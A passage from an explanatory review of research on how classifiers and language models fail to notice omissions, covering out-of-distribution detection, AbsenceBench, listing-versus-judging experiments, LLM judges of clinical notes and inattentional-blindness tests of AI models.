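A few such pictures can have a large effect. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training pictures fit the shortcut and have p = 0.99, and the other ten show white dogs that the network confidently gets wrong, with p = 0.01. The 990 pictures contribute a total push of 990 × 0.01 = 9.9, and the ten white dogs contribute 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, so one per cent of the pictures supplies half of the total. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this shift can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models. The shift is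 not always enough, as the blond men show. A network can also respond by memorising the exceptions one by one, and the paper cites earlier work that found a small subset of neurons was responsible for fitting such atypical examples.

### Detecting novelty by the absence of the familiar

If a classifier has learned only the features its task required, a detector built on it can use only those features. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why such detectors work at all. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) and work by other researchers have since built on this hypothesis.

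The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, by multiplying the activation of each learned feature by a weight for that label and adding up the results. A simple way to detect new kinds of object is to raise an alarm when the highest logit is low. Suppose the label "cat" has a weight of 2 for fur and 3 for whiskers. A picture of a cat with activations of 3 and 2 gets a logit of 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. A horse might activate fur just as strongly and whiskers not at all, for a logit of 6. A detector with a threshold of 8 would flag the horse, but only because the whiskers are missing, since the classifier has no feature for hooves or a mane. According to the familiarity hypothesis, real detectors of this type also succeed mainly by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

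To test this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and blurred the main object in each picture while leaving the background sharp. A feature whose activation changed had to depend at least partly on the object. They then examined 857 pictures of objects from seven other categories. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for nearly all of the variation in the novelty score. In the picture that looked most novel to the detector, weak activation of these features lowered the logit by 6.2, and all other features together lowered it by about 1.3.

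If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should make it look novel, and blurring had this effect. The researchers measured it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.67 with sharp pictures and fell to 0.54 when the known objects were blurred.

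The hypothesis also predicts the opposite error. If a new object appears next to a familiar one, the familiar object activates its usual features, the highest logit stays high, and the detector does not flag the picture. In the example above, a picture of a horse standing beside a cat would still score about 12. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this prediction, and they excluded pictures with several objects from the blurring study. They suggest finding the objects in a picture first, then scoring each one separately, but this works only if the first step finds the new object.

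Some new objects also activate familiar features by themselves. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to mistake new categories for known ones they closely resemble, with high confidence.

Training an image classifier on more categories helps it detect objects from categories it has never seen. In one of Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, a network trained on ten categories detected new ones with an AUROC of 0.76. Training on 80 additional categories raised this to 0.89, even though the detector still used only the logits of the original ten. The extra categories required the network to learn more features, some of which helped separate known objects from new ones.

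Sivaprasad and Fritz try to measure novelty more directly. They use a type of network whose computation on a picture can be summarised as a single linear transformation, and compare this summary with the picture. They treat the parts of the picture that the summary does not account for as novel. Adding this novelty score to a familiarity score reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks.

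### The wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a broader criticism of detectors built on classifiers. Feature-based detectors check whether an input's features are far from those of the training examples, while uncertainty-based detectors check whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Either result may not tell a developer whether the input comes from a different source, which is what the developer wants to know.

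A network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. A standard feature-based detector separated the dogs from the training categories with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. Fur, for example, would separate a cat from an airplane or a truck, but dogs have it too, and nothing in the task required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A better distance formula would not have helped much, because the features mostly did not capture that difference.

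Three categories are very few, so Li and colleagues also studied networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They estimated the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve by training an "oracle", a simple classifier, on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector has no access to the unfamiliar ones. Even with this advantage, the oracle made errors on difficult test sets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is a little too strong, because the oracle was limited to a linear boundary and a more flexible classifier might have done better.

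Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they also measure irrelevant differences. Restricting one detector to the most useful directions in its features raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding these directions required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, which is consistent with the theorem that no score can detect every source.

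Using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar pictures has different problems. A photograph that shows several objects can leave the classifier unsure which label to choose even though it comes from the training distribution, and detectors had trouble telling such photographs from unfamiliar ones (AUROC about 0.6). Many unfamiliar pictures also cause no uncertainty. Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. With the most common score, the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, detectors also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures across 14 models and three test sets.

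They go on to test several proposed remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection on most test sets with new categories, but it reduced accuracy by over ten percentage points on familiar categories in an unfamiliar form.
- **An extra label for "other"** works if the examples of "other" resemble what the system later meets. A network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
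- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods** estimate how uncertain a model is because its data are limited. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In an experiment with one such method, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Larger models trained on more data** do learn more of the relevant features, but slowly. The largest one they studied, trained on internet-scale data, still had an oracle error of more than 5% on the hardest test set.

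Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived, but their results support a more moderate view for large models. Most detectors do much better than chance on many test sets, and broader training improves them, as Dietterich and Guyer also found. The criticism is strongest for a narrow classifier whose operator treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that an input is familiar.

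### Recovering what the final layer discards

Some of the information missing from the output is still present in the network. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the weights of the last layer. A feature that helps recognise trucks may be useless for recognising cats, so training gives it a weight close to zero in the "cat" logit. If a new object activates both the cat features and the truck feature, the "cat" logit is nearly the same as for an ordinary cat, even though the combination is very unusual.

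COSTARR therefore uses the features both before and after the last layer weights them. For each label, it averages each of these two sets of numbers over the training examples that the network classified correctly, and stores the results. For a new picture, it takes the label with the highest logit, measures how similar the picture's numbers are to that label's stored averages, and multiplies the similarity by the logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A low result means the picture is probably unfamiliar or misclassified. The method needs no retraining and adds very little computation.

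For one ImageNet category, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared 40 known pictures with the unfamiliar pictures that the network most confidently assigned to that category. The two groups had similar average logits, at 8.96 and 8.14, but their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

The overall gains were smaller. The researchers measured accuracy on known and unknown pictures together, using a threshold chosen beforehand on other data. The unknown pictures came from NINCO, a set that its makers checked for overlap with ImageNet. With an older network, ResNet-50, COSTARR scored 0.693 and the next best method 0.675. With a newer one, Hiera-H, the scores were 0.788 and 0.758, and with a third they were nearly equal (0.756 and 0.755). COSTARR came first in all 20 combinations of network and test set in the main comparison. When the researchers removed parts of the method, the unweighted features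 alone performed almost as well as the full version on the newer networks, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend much on the exact formula.

This partly answers Li and colleagues' criticism by showing that detectors can make better use of the features a network has learned, and so narrow the gap between real detectors and the oracle. But COSTARR cannot recover a distinction that the features do not contain, so if dogs and cats produce the same features, they receive the same score.

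### How much carries over to language models

Language models also train on cross-entropy loss, applied to the next token, so a token that a model already predicts with a probability of 0.99 contributes little to further learning. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes the related argument that this loss gives identical gradients to a model that has learned only what tends to occur together and to one that has learned what causes what, because observational text does not distinguish the two.

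Shortcuts also appear in language models trained for a narrow task. The same paper cites a 2019 study in which BERT, an early language model, relied on superficial clues, such as shared words, to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Li and colleagues tested BART, another early model, which had reached 96% accuracy on a similar task. They used detectors based on BART's uncertainty to flag unfamiliar examples, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The detectors also accepted about 95% of examples from a dataset of image captions and between 83% and 88% from a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles.

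Both models, like the image classifiers, had learned to choose among a few labels. A general language model has a far broader objective. To predict the next word in legal contracts, veterinary textbooks and chess commentary, it has to represent many distinctions, including the one between cats and dogs. It is therefore much harder to claim that its training never required a given feature, and researchers would have to show this for each feature. The claim is most plausible for things that people rarely write down, or that are always easy to guess from the surrounding text by other means.

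Developers also train language models further on human or automated ratings of whole answers, where the reward replaces the probability of a known correct token. What this stage teaches a model to leave out depends on whether the raters detect and penalise omissions, so the factor 1 − p does not explain it by itself.

The classifier experiments also do not cover factors that a model represents but does not mention, such as the cancellation clause in the contract example. To study these omissions, researchers have to examine the model's answers.

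## Tests with planted omissions

To measure whether a model finds omissions, researchers need a document with a known gap. The simplest way to make one is to delete something from a complete document and record the deletion, which serves as the reference list. Most of these tests measure whether a model can find a gap in a text it reads, which is a different skill from writing a complete answer. One group tested both skills on the same material.

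### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave language models an unusually easy version of the task. Each of their 4,302 test items consists of an original document and a copy that lacks about a tenth of its lines. The model sees both and has to list the missing lines and nothing else. The documents come from three domains:

- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, where the prompt describes the copy as a student's recitation
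- sequences of numbers, such as 117, 121, 125 and so on
- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code

The two versions together average about 5,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows. A simple program that compared the documents line by line would get every item right.

The researchers scored answers by F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, because recall alone would reward a model for copying out the whole original. If a tenth of the lines were missing, copying everything would give 100% recall but 10% precision, for an F1 of 18.

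Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71.2. It scored 87.3 on poems and 95.4 on numbers but only 30.9 on pull requests, where no model scored above 40. Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, averaged 14.7, although it had a perfect score on documents of the same length in the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find an out-of-place sentence in a long text.

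Fu and colleagues also tested additions by inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset instead of deleting lines, and asked three models to list the inserted lines. All three scored close to 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests. The same models scored 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a line of Harry Potter stands out in a poem and a model can spot it without looking at the original, while a poem with a line missing often still reads normally. Inserting other lines by the same poet would have made the comparison fairer.

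Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model to check a nearly complete document. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are missing, many of them are consecutive, so a model that has found the start of a gap can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still in the edited copy. When few lines are missing, the gaps are scattered and the model has to find each one separately.

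### The attention hypothesis

The researchers then marked each gap with the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Marking the gaps with a row of underscores also raised scores, but by less.

They attribute this to how language models process text. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes a "query", compares it with "keys" computed from the tokens before it, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy and therefore no keys, so the model has nothing to attend to at the gap unless a placeholder there supplies a key.

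The experiment is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. A placeholder also shows how many gaps there are and where, which would help any reader. And the missing line is still in the original, so a model could look for each line of the original in the copy. It would then need to notice when a search failed. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis.

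These scores are from early 2025. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4, a slightly later model, as part of a project on whether coding agents can rebuild published benchmarks from a structured description. The model scored about 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. They report two scores for pull requests, 23.4 and 44.7, which put the average at either 74.0 or 81.1. Two of the three domains were close to solved within one generation of models, while pull requests remained hard. AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026, so its ranking gives little idea of how current models would do.

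### Judging items and listing them

To find a missing line, a model has to recognise that the line is missing and write it down along with the other missing lines. Chen and colleagues separate these skills in their 15-word task, described earlier, by comparing how well a model judges the words one at a time with how well it lists all the words that fit a rule.

They describe listing as a series of choices followed by a decision to stop. If the model writes the items e₁, e₂, …, eₖ, the probability of that list is

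P(list) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ).

Each factor depends on what the model has already written. Suppose the rule is "contains a double letter", the words include "apple", "letter" and "balloon", and the model writes "apple, balloon" and stops. It has left out "letter" without having to answer whether that word fits the rule. When the model judges the words one at a time, it has to answer for "letter" whether or not it would have included it in a list.

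The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, without reasoning. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Model size | Listing all words that fit | Judging one word at a time | Writing the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
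| 7 billion | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| 72 billion | 0.483 | 0.769 | not tested |

Larger models were better at both listing and judging, but the gap between the two stayed at about 0.25 to 0.34. The gap also appeared with numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime", where judging scored 0.94 to 1.00 and listing scored 0.66 to 0.79.

For the last column, the model wrote a short Python function that accepts words that fit the rule, and a computer applied it to the list. Even the smallest model was almost perfect at this, since the prompt stated the rule and the model only had to translate it into code. The result shows that the models understood the task but failed at producing the set of words. It also suggests that where a rule exists, an easy remedy is to ask for the rule and let a program do the listing.

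This problem is separate from the trade-off between consistency and breadth, because the model is given all the candidates and there are only 15.

### What makes listing hard

Chen and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap, including that the model stops too early. They replaced the free list with a form that had a checkbox for every word, so the model could not stop early or skip a word. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.396 to 0.528. (The starting score is lower than in the table partly because this experiment allowed shorter answers.) This was still far below its score of 0.761 for judging words separately, so stopping early explains only part of the gap. For the smallest model, copying was a large part of the problem, since 42% of the items it listed were not among the 15 words.

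Another explanation is that developers train chatbots to give short answers. To test this, the researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after chatbot training. The two versions scored almost the same, at 0.384 and 0.382. The earlier version wrote too many words, 8.5 on average when only 4.9 were correct. Many of the errors in these lists were therefore wrongly included words, which somewhat weakens the paper's emphasis on silent omissions.

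Asking repeatedly did not help much either. In one experiment, researchers pooled ten lists from a model and had the same model judge every candidate. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the correct items, and the model was poor at judging its own suggestions. The final lists were no better overall than a single attempt.

Reasoning before answering did help. It nearly eliminated the gap for GPT-5.1, as the first section described, and raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.881 to 0.964 on listing, compared with 0.999 for judging with reasoning. A model that reasons can check each word against the rule before writing the list, which turns listing into a series of judgements. The gap on word lists is therefore a weakness of answering in one pass, and a user can largely avoid it by letting the model reason first.

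Reasoning helps less reliably in the program-testing task mentioned earlier, which has no compact rule. The "set" there is all the correct ways to write a program, and the tests should accept every one. The Qwen2.5 models wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions. Reasoning raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.650 to 0.864, still below the 0.960 it scored when judging solutions. GPT-5.1 did not improve with reasoning.

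The errors in these tests have a different cause from those in the word lists. In a sample of 164 test suites, 115 ran properly but rejected the standard solution because the model had miscalculated what the program should return, not because it had forgotten the solution. Chen and colleagues found that discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution cut the rate of false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less. But only 5% to 39% of the suites survived, and the method works only when a correct solution is already available.

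### Planted additions and deletions

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. For 240 word meanings, they took the list of synonyms in WordNet and made two flawed versions, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words deleted. They asked a model to review each list and say which words to remove or add. They also gave it the unaltered lists to see how often it would propose unnecessary changes.

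| Reviewer | Added words it caught | Deleted words it restored | Ratio | Words it added to each unaltered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.6% | 10.0% | 7.1 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 5.8 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 2.3 | 5.46 |

Additions were easier to catch than omissions at all three model sizes. The paper describes the asymmetry as six- to sevenfold at every scale, but the ratio fell to 2.3 for the largest model. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to "flooding". The largest model suggested about five times as many additions to the unaltered lists as the smaller ones did, and a reviewer that suggests more words is more likely to include the missing ones. This explanation is plausible, although 5.46 probably overstates the problem, since some of those words may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

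In a repeat of the experiment on the 15-word lists, GPT-5.1 could see every candidate and the rule. It caught 94% of the planted additions and 64% of the deletions, a much smaller difference than before. However, it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates from the detection rates leaves 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for deletions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the synonym lists, the figure for deletions was −0.27.

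The subtraction is rather strict, because the reviewer gets credit for a deletion only if it names the missing word, while any addition to a complete list counts as a false alarm. A negative result means that a user could not tell whether a list was incomplete from whether GPT-5.1 suggested an addition. Because the scoring is strict, it doesn't mean that the reviewer was worse than guessing at naming missing words.

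Incomplete lists can also affect later models, because developers use answer keys written by models to decide which answers to reward in training. Correct answers missing from the key get no reward. In an experiment with number rules, Chen and colleagues trained a small model with a key that contained 93% of the correct answers. It reached 95.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for a model trained with a complete key, and the complete key did better in all six pairs of runs. In a synonym task the gap was 18.5 percentage points, but the researchers scored both models against WordNet, which favoured the one trained on WordNet's lists. They had also predicted that training would make the model stop giving correct answers missing from the key, creating a blind spot, but this did not happen in their fairly short training runs.

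### Judging clinical notes

Fox and colleagues studied notes of medical consultations, which are much closer than word lists to the documents people want checked. Companies sell AI "scribes" that draft these notes from a recording. The companies often check the notes with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems it finds.

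The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a twin with one planted error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and a commission in the other 202. They used 495 pairs in the main evaluation, 293 of them with omissions.

Removing a fact from a note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and the note also had to read naturally after the deletion. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by a panel of models. The researchers therefore also included notes that still contained a fragment of the fact or stated it elsewhere.

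The first measure of the judges, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean version. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5. In practice, nobody has a clean version to compare with, so the second measure compares how often the judge flags a single note with an omission and how often it flags a single clean note.

The eight basic judges differed in three ways: whether the prompt mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Their paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions but from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, so the worst judge on omissions was at chance even with the complete note available for comparison.

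None of the judges was usable on single notes. The yes-or-no judges that were asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean notes. The scoring judges raised fewer false alarms but caught almost none of the omissions.

All of these judges used the same GPT-family model without reasoning. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, commissions were again much easier to detect (0.95 and 0.96, against 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions). But one of the Gemini judges detected about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, so a judge's performance on single notes depends on the model.

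### Remedies that failed

Most simple changes to the judges had small effects. Asking about completeness and using a score each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average, and combining eight answers added less.

One of the judges was already in commercial use, and its prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line lowered detection slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. This was the only change of wording that improved detection without raising false alarms, but the judge still missed about three out of four omissions.

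The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, but the improvements disappeared on consultations it had not used. The best prompt from an early search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. At first this prompt did no better than the others, because the researchers had turned reasoning off and limited the length of the answers, so the judge had no room to follow the instruction.

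### Listing the facts and checking each one

Two methods detected omissions at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Both use a series of questions about particular facts instead of the question "Is anything missing?"

The first method is a pipeline. A model extracts the important facts from the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The second method is the prompt GEPA had found, this time with reasoning on. It does the whole job in one call, and the researchers flag any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

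| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, commissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best yes-or-no judge | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Best scoring judge | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods miss most of the omissions, but the single prompt catches more and costs 4.6 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms and identifies the missing fact, which makes a flag much easier to act on. It is poor at spotting additions and alterations because an invented symptom, for example, doesn't remove any of the listed facts.

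Fox and colleagues tested which part of the method helps. They gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for a single score, and its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786 on the same notes. The list accounts for roughly a third of that improvement, and most of the rest comes from having to judge every item. Reasoning alone raised the ordinary judge's discrimination to 0.670, about half of the same improvement.

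Detection also depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Deleting one fact out of about 38 barely changes the share of listed facts that a note contains, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In one test, a threshold on this share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms.

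The pipeline's results warrant caution. Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline, and they build evaluation tools commercially at Composo. The pipeline also resembles the procedure they used to build the benchmark, which began by extracting facts from transcripts, and some steps use the same models. A physician reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge, without knowing which judgment came from which system, and sided with the pipeline in all ten. However, the researchers selected those disagreements, and the physician was one of the researchers.

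They have a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity. A generic fact-checking recipe, with different prompts and another model to extract the facts, scored 0.801 on the notes where the simpler pipeline scored 0.786. They also released the benchmark, prompts and judgements so that others can check the results. But the generic recipe was useless as an alarm because it flagged 98.7% of clean notes. It listed about 62 facts per consultation, including many that no sensible note would contain. A checker of this kind needs a good standard for deciding which of the facts it lists are relevant enough to belong in a note.

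Both methods also fail when the main statement of a fact is missing but the note mentions the fact somewhere else. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the single prompt caught 4. These omissions can still matter, because in 55 of the 61 such cases that the researchers built, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor looking for the fact might not see it.

### Comparing the explanations

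The three papers offer different explanations for why models miss omissions. Fu and colleagues point to attention, which has nothing to match where something is missing. Chen and colleagues point to the difficulty of producing a whole set in one pass. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question about what is missing gives the model nothing to check.

Attention may well make the task harder, but the later results show that it isn't a hard limit, at least for simple texts. Claude Sonnet 4 found nearly all the missing lines in poems, and reasoning closed the gap on word lists without changing the model's architecture. The attention hypothesis would also be less plausible if human readers had the same difficulty, but studies have had conflicting results on whether they do.

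The difficulty of writing a list can't be the whole explanation either. The judges of clinical notes only had to give a verdict or a score, yet they did badly on omissions and well on commissions. In AbsenceBench, the models had to list insertions as well as omissions, and they did much better on insertions.

The explanation by Fox and colleagues fits more of the evidence. Reasoning through a word list, filling in checkboxes and checking a note fact by fact all help, and all give the model a specific item to look for. But the explanation covers only which tasks are easier, not what happens inside the model, so it is compatible with either of the others. A useful test would be to give a model two versions of a poem and ask which lines are extra in the longer one. The correct answer is the same as when asking which lines are missing from the shorter one, so any difference in scores would come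 from how the question directs the model's search.

### What planted gaps cannot show

In all of these tests, someone already knew what to remove. The tests therefore measure how well a model finds the kinds of gaps researchers thought of, but they can't reveal a class of factors that nobody had listed. In the clinical benchmark, a model extracted the facts from the transcripts, so a fact that it systematically overlooked could never have become a planted omission. Comparing the extracted facts with scripted consultations reduces this problem, but only for facts that the scriptwriters had written down.

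Planted gaps also differ from natural ones in which facts are missing. Researchers choose a fact to delete for reasons unrelated to whether a model would notice it. A model may omit a fact from its own note because it failed to identify the fact as important, and a judge built on a similar model may miss the omission for the same reason. If so, tests with planted gaps would overestimate how well such a judge does in practice.

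*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers by language models, provides some evidence from omissions that nobody planted. It compared an LLM judge with a structured evaluation based on a checklist of critical actions. The judge found no harmful omission in 477 (86.6%) of the 551 answers that the structured evaluation marked as containing one. This may be partly because the judge's instructions included a preliminary question that the structured evaluation left out.

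Fox and colleagues also ran their methods on 261 real notes by commercial scribes. A panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no problem in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and the single prompt flagged 85.1%, much higher rates than on the planted errors. But the pipeline also flagged 22.4% of the cleared notes, and the single prompt 44.2%. Real notes leave out many small things, and the panel may have missed omissions in some of the notes it cleared, so these false-alarm rates are upper limits. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the cleared notes. A developer who set the threshold on artificial notes would therefore have to set it again on real ones.

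Checking facts one by one also depends on having a source that contains them. A consultation has a transcript, and a model can extract a list of facts from it before looking at the note, but the checker won't check for any fact that the extraction missed. A report on a project's risks has no such source, so the checker would have to come up with the list of risks itself, and it could easily miss the same ones as the report.

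## Experiments in which a narrow instruction hides a finding

Researchers can also study omissions by keeping the input the same and changing the task. If a model reports a finding under one instruction and leaves it out under another, the task caused the omission, as in the earlier contract example. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) ran the most direct such experiment on AI models, with a design borrowed from research on human attention.

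### Inattentional blindness in people

Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count one basketball team's passes. Halfway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks into view, pounds their chest and leaves. *A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) reports that about half of viewers miss the gorilla while counting, but hardly anyone misses it when simply watching.

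Experts can also miss findings they were not asked to look for. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. One scan also contained a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla. Shin reports that 83% of the radiologists did not mention it, although many had looked directly at it. Radiologists have little reason to expect a gorilla, but the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes studies that used medically important findings, such as a large breast mass. The wording of a question can be enough to make experts miss a finding. In a study that Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

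*Jurassic Mark* (Boger, Most and Franconeri, 2021) tested the effect with scatter plots. Participants saw plots in quick succession and had to judge the position of the blue crosses. In two of the plots, the green circles formed a dinosaur. When each plot stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, 11 of 18 participants missed the dinosaur. In a control group that saw the same plots but only had to watch for "anything unusual", 2 of 19 missed it. With one second per plot, 14 of 15 participants missed it when judging the crosses, compared with 5 of 20 in the control group.

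Some participants who said they had seen the dinosaur may have been guessing. In the slower control group, five of them also reported a gorilla, which none of the plots contained. If we treat everyone in the two slower groups who also reported things that weren't there as having missed the dinosaur, the miss rates become 72% with the narrow task and 37% without it, a smaller but still large difference.

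### One description, three instructions

Shin defines the inattentional gap for a model m and a case i as

gap(m, i) = R_open(m, i) − R_task(m, i),

where R is 1 if the model reports the important finding and 0 if it does not. R_open refers to an open instruction and R_task to a narrow one. Only cases with R_open = 1 count towards a model's average gap, which is therefore the share of reportable findings that disappear under the narrow instruction. Findings that the model misses even under the open instruction drop out of the calculation.

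For the main experiment, Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight unrelated but dangerous findings to make 64 short texts. One of the findings was a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air compresses a lung. Four models received each text with three different instructions:

- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.
- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
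- The exclusive instruction asked for the nodule only and told the model not to mention anything else.

Two LLM judges read each response, and a finding counted as reported only if both agreed that the response included it. The table shows the share of responses that reported the dangerous finding.

| Model | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
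| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The focused results are the most striking, because a model asked for a detailed work-up can still mention an emergency. The larger OpenAI model did no better than the smaller one.

The figures for the OpenAI models are probably somewhat too low. The judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they would have missed any warning that came later. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the focused condition and gave the judges the full responses. The share of findings that the two OpenAI models reported rose, but only to 19% to 20%. The models may also have changed in the meantime, so showing the judges the full responses may not explain the whole increase.

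The repeat also checked whether responses contained the requested nodule work-up, and across all four models 91% did. For the two OpenAI models, between 69% and 75% of responses contained the work-up but omitted the dangerous finding. A hospital that graded only the work-ups would have given most of these responses good marks.

Shin repeated the experiment with 36 driving scenarios, each pairing a description of the vehicle ahead with a hazard such as a child entering the road. When asked for the lead vehicle's status, the four models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. When told to report only the lead vehicle, they still mentioned it in 8% to 33%. Shin attributes the smaller gap to the hazards being more conspicuous. That is plausible, but a question about a vehicle's status is also less demanding than a detailed medical work-up, and a child in the road bears directly on what the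 driver should do next.

### Counting ribs

In the text experiment, the dangerous finding was already written out. To test whether the effect extends to vision, Shin added a yellow star or a translucent disc to the left or right lung area of 12 chest images, which made 48 pictures. The narrow instruction was to count the pairs of ribs, and the open one was to describe everything in the picture, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

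GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star while counting ribs, but they reported it in 96% and 79% of pictures under the open instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it in 12 of 24 pictures while counting and in 19 of 24 under the open instruction. All 12 were among the 19, so under the narrow task the model omitted 7 of the 19 stars it could report, a gap of 0.37. Results for the disc were similar.

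However, the open instruction practically told the models to look for an added object, and a system message had already described the pictures as synthetic. Under this instruction, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the pictures that had none. All four models could still tell the two kinds of picture apart, so guessing does not explain the result. But "describe this picture" would have been a fairer comparison, and closer to simply watching the basketball video.

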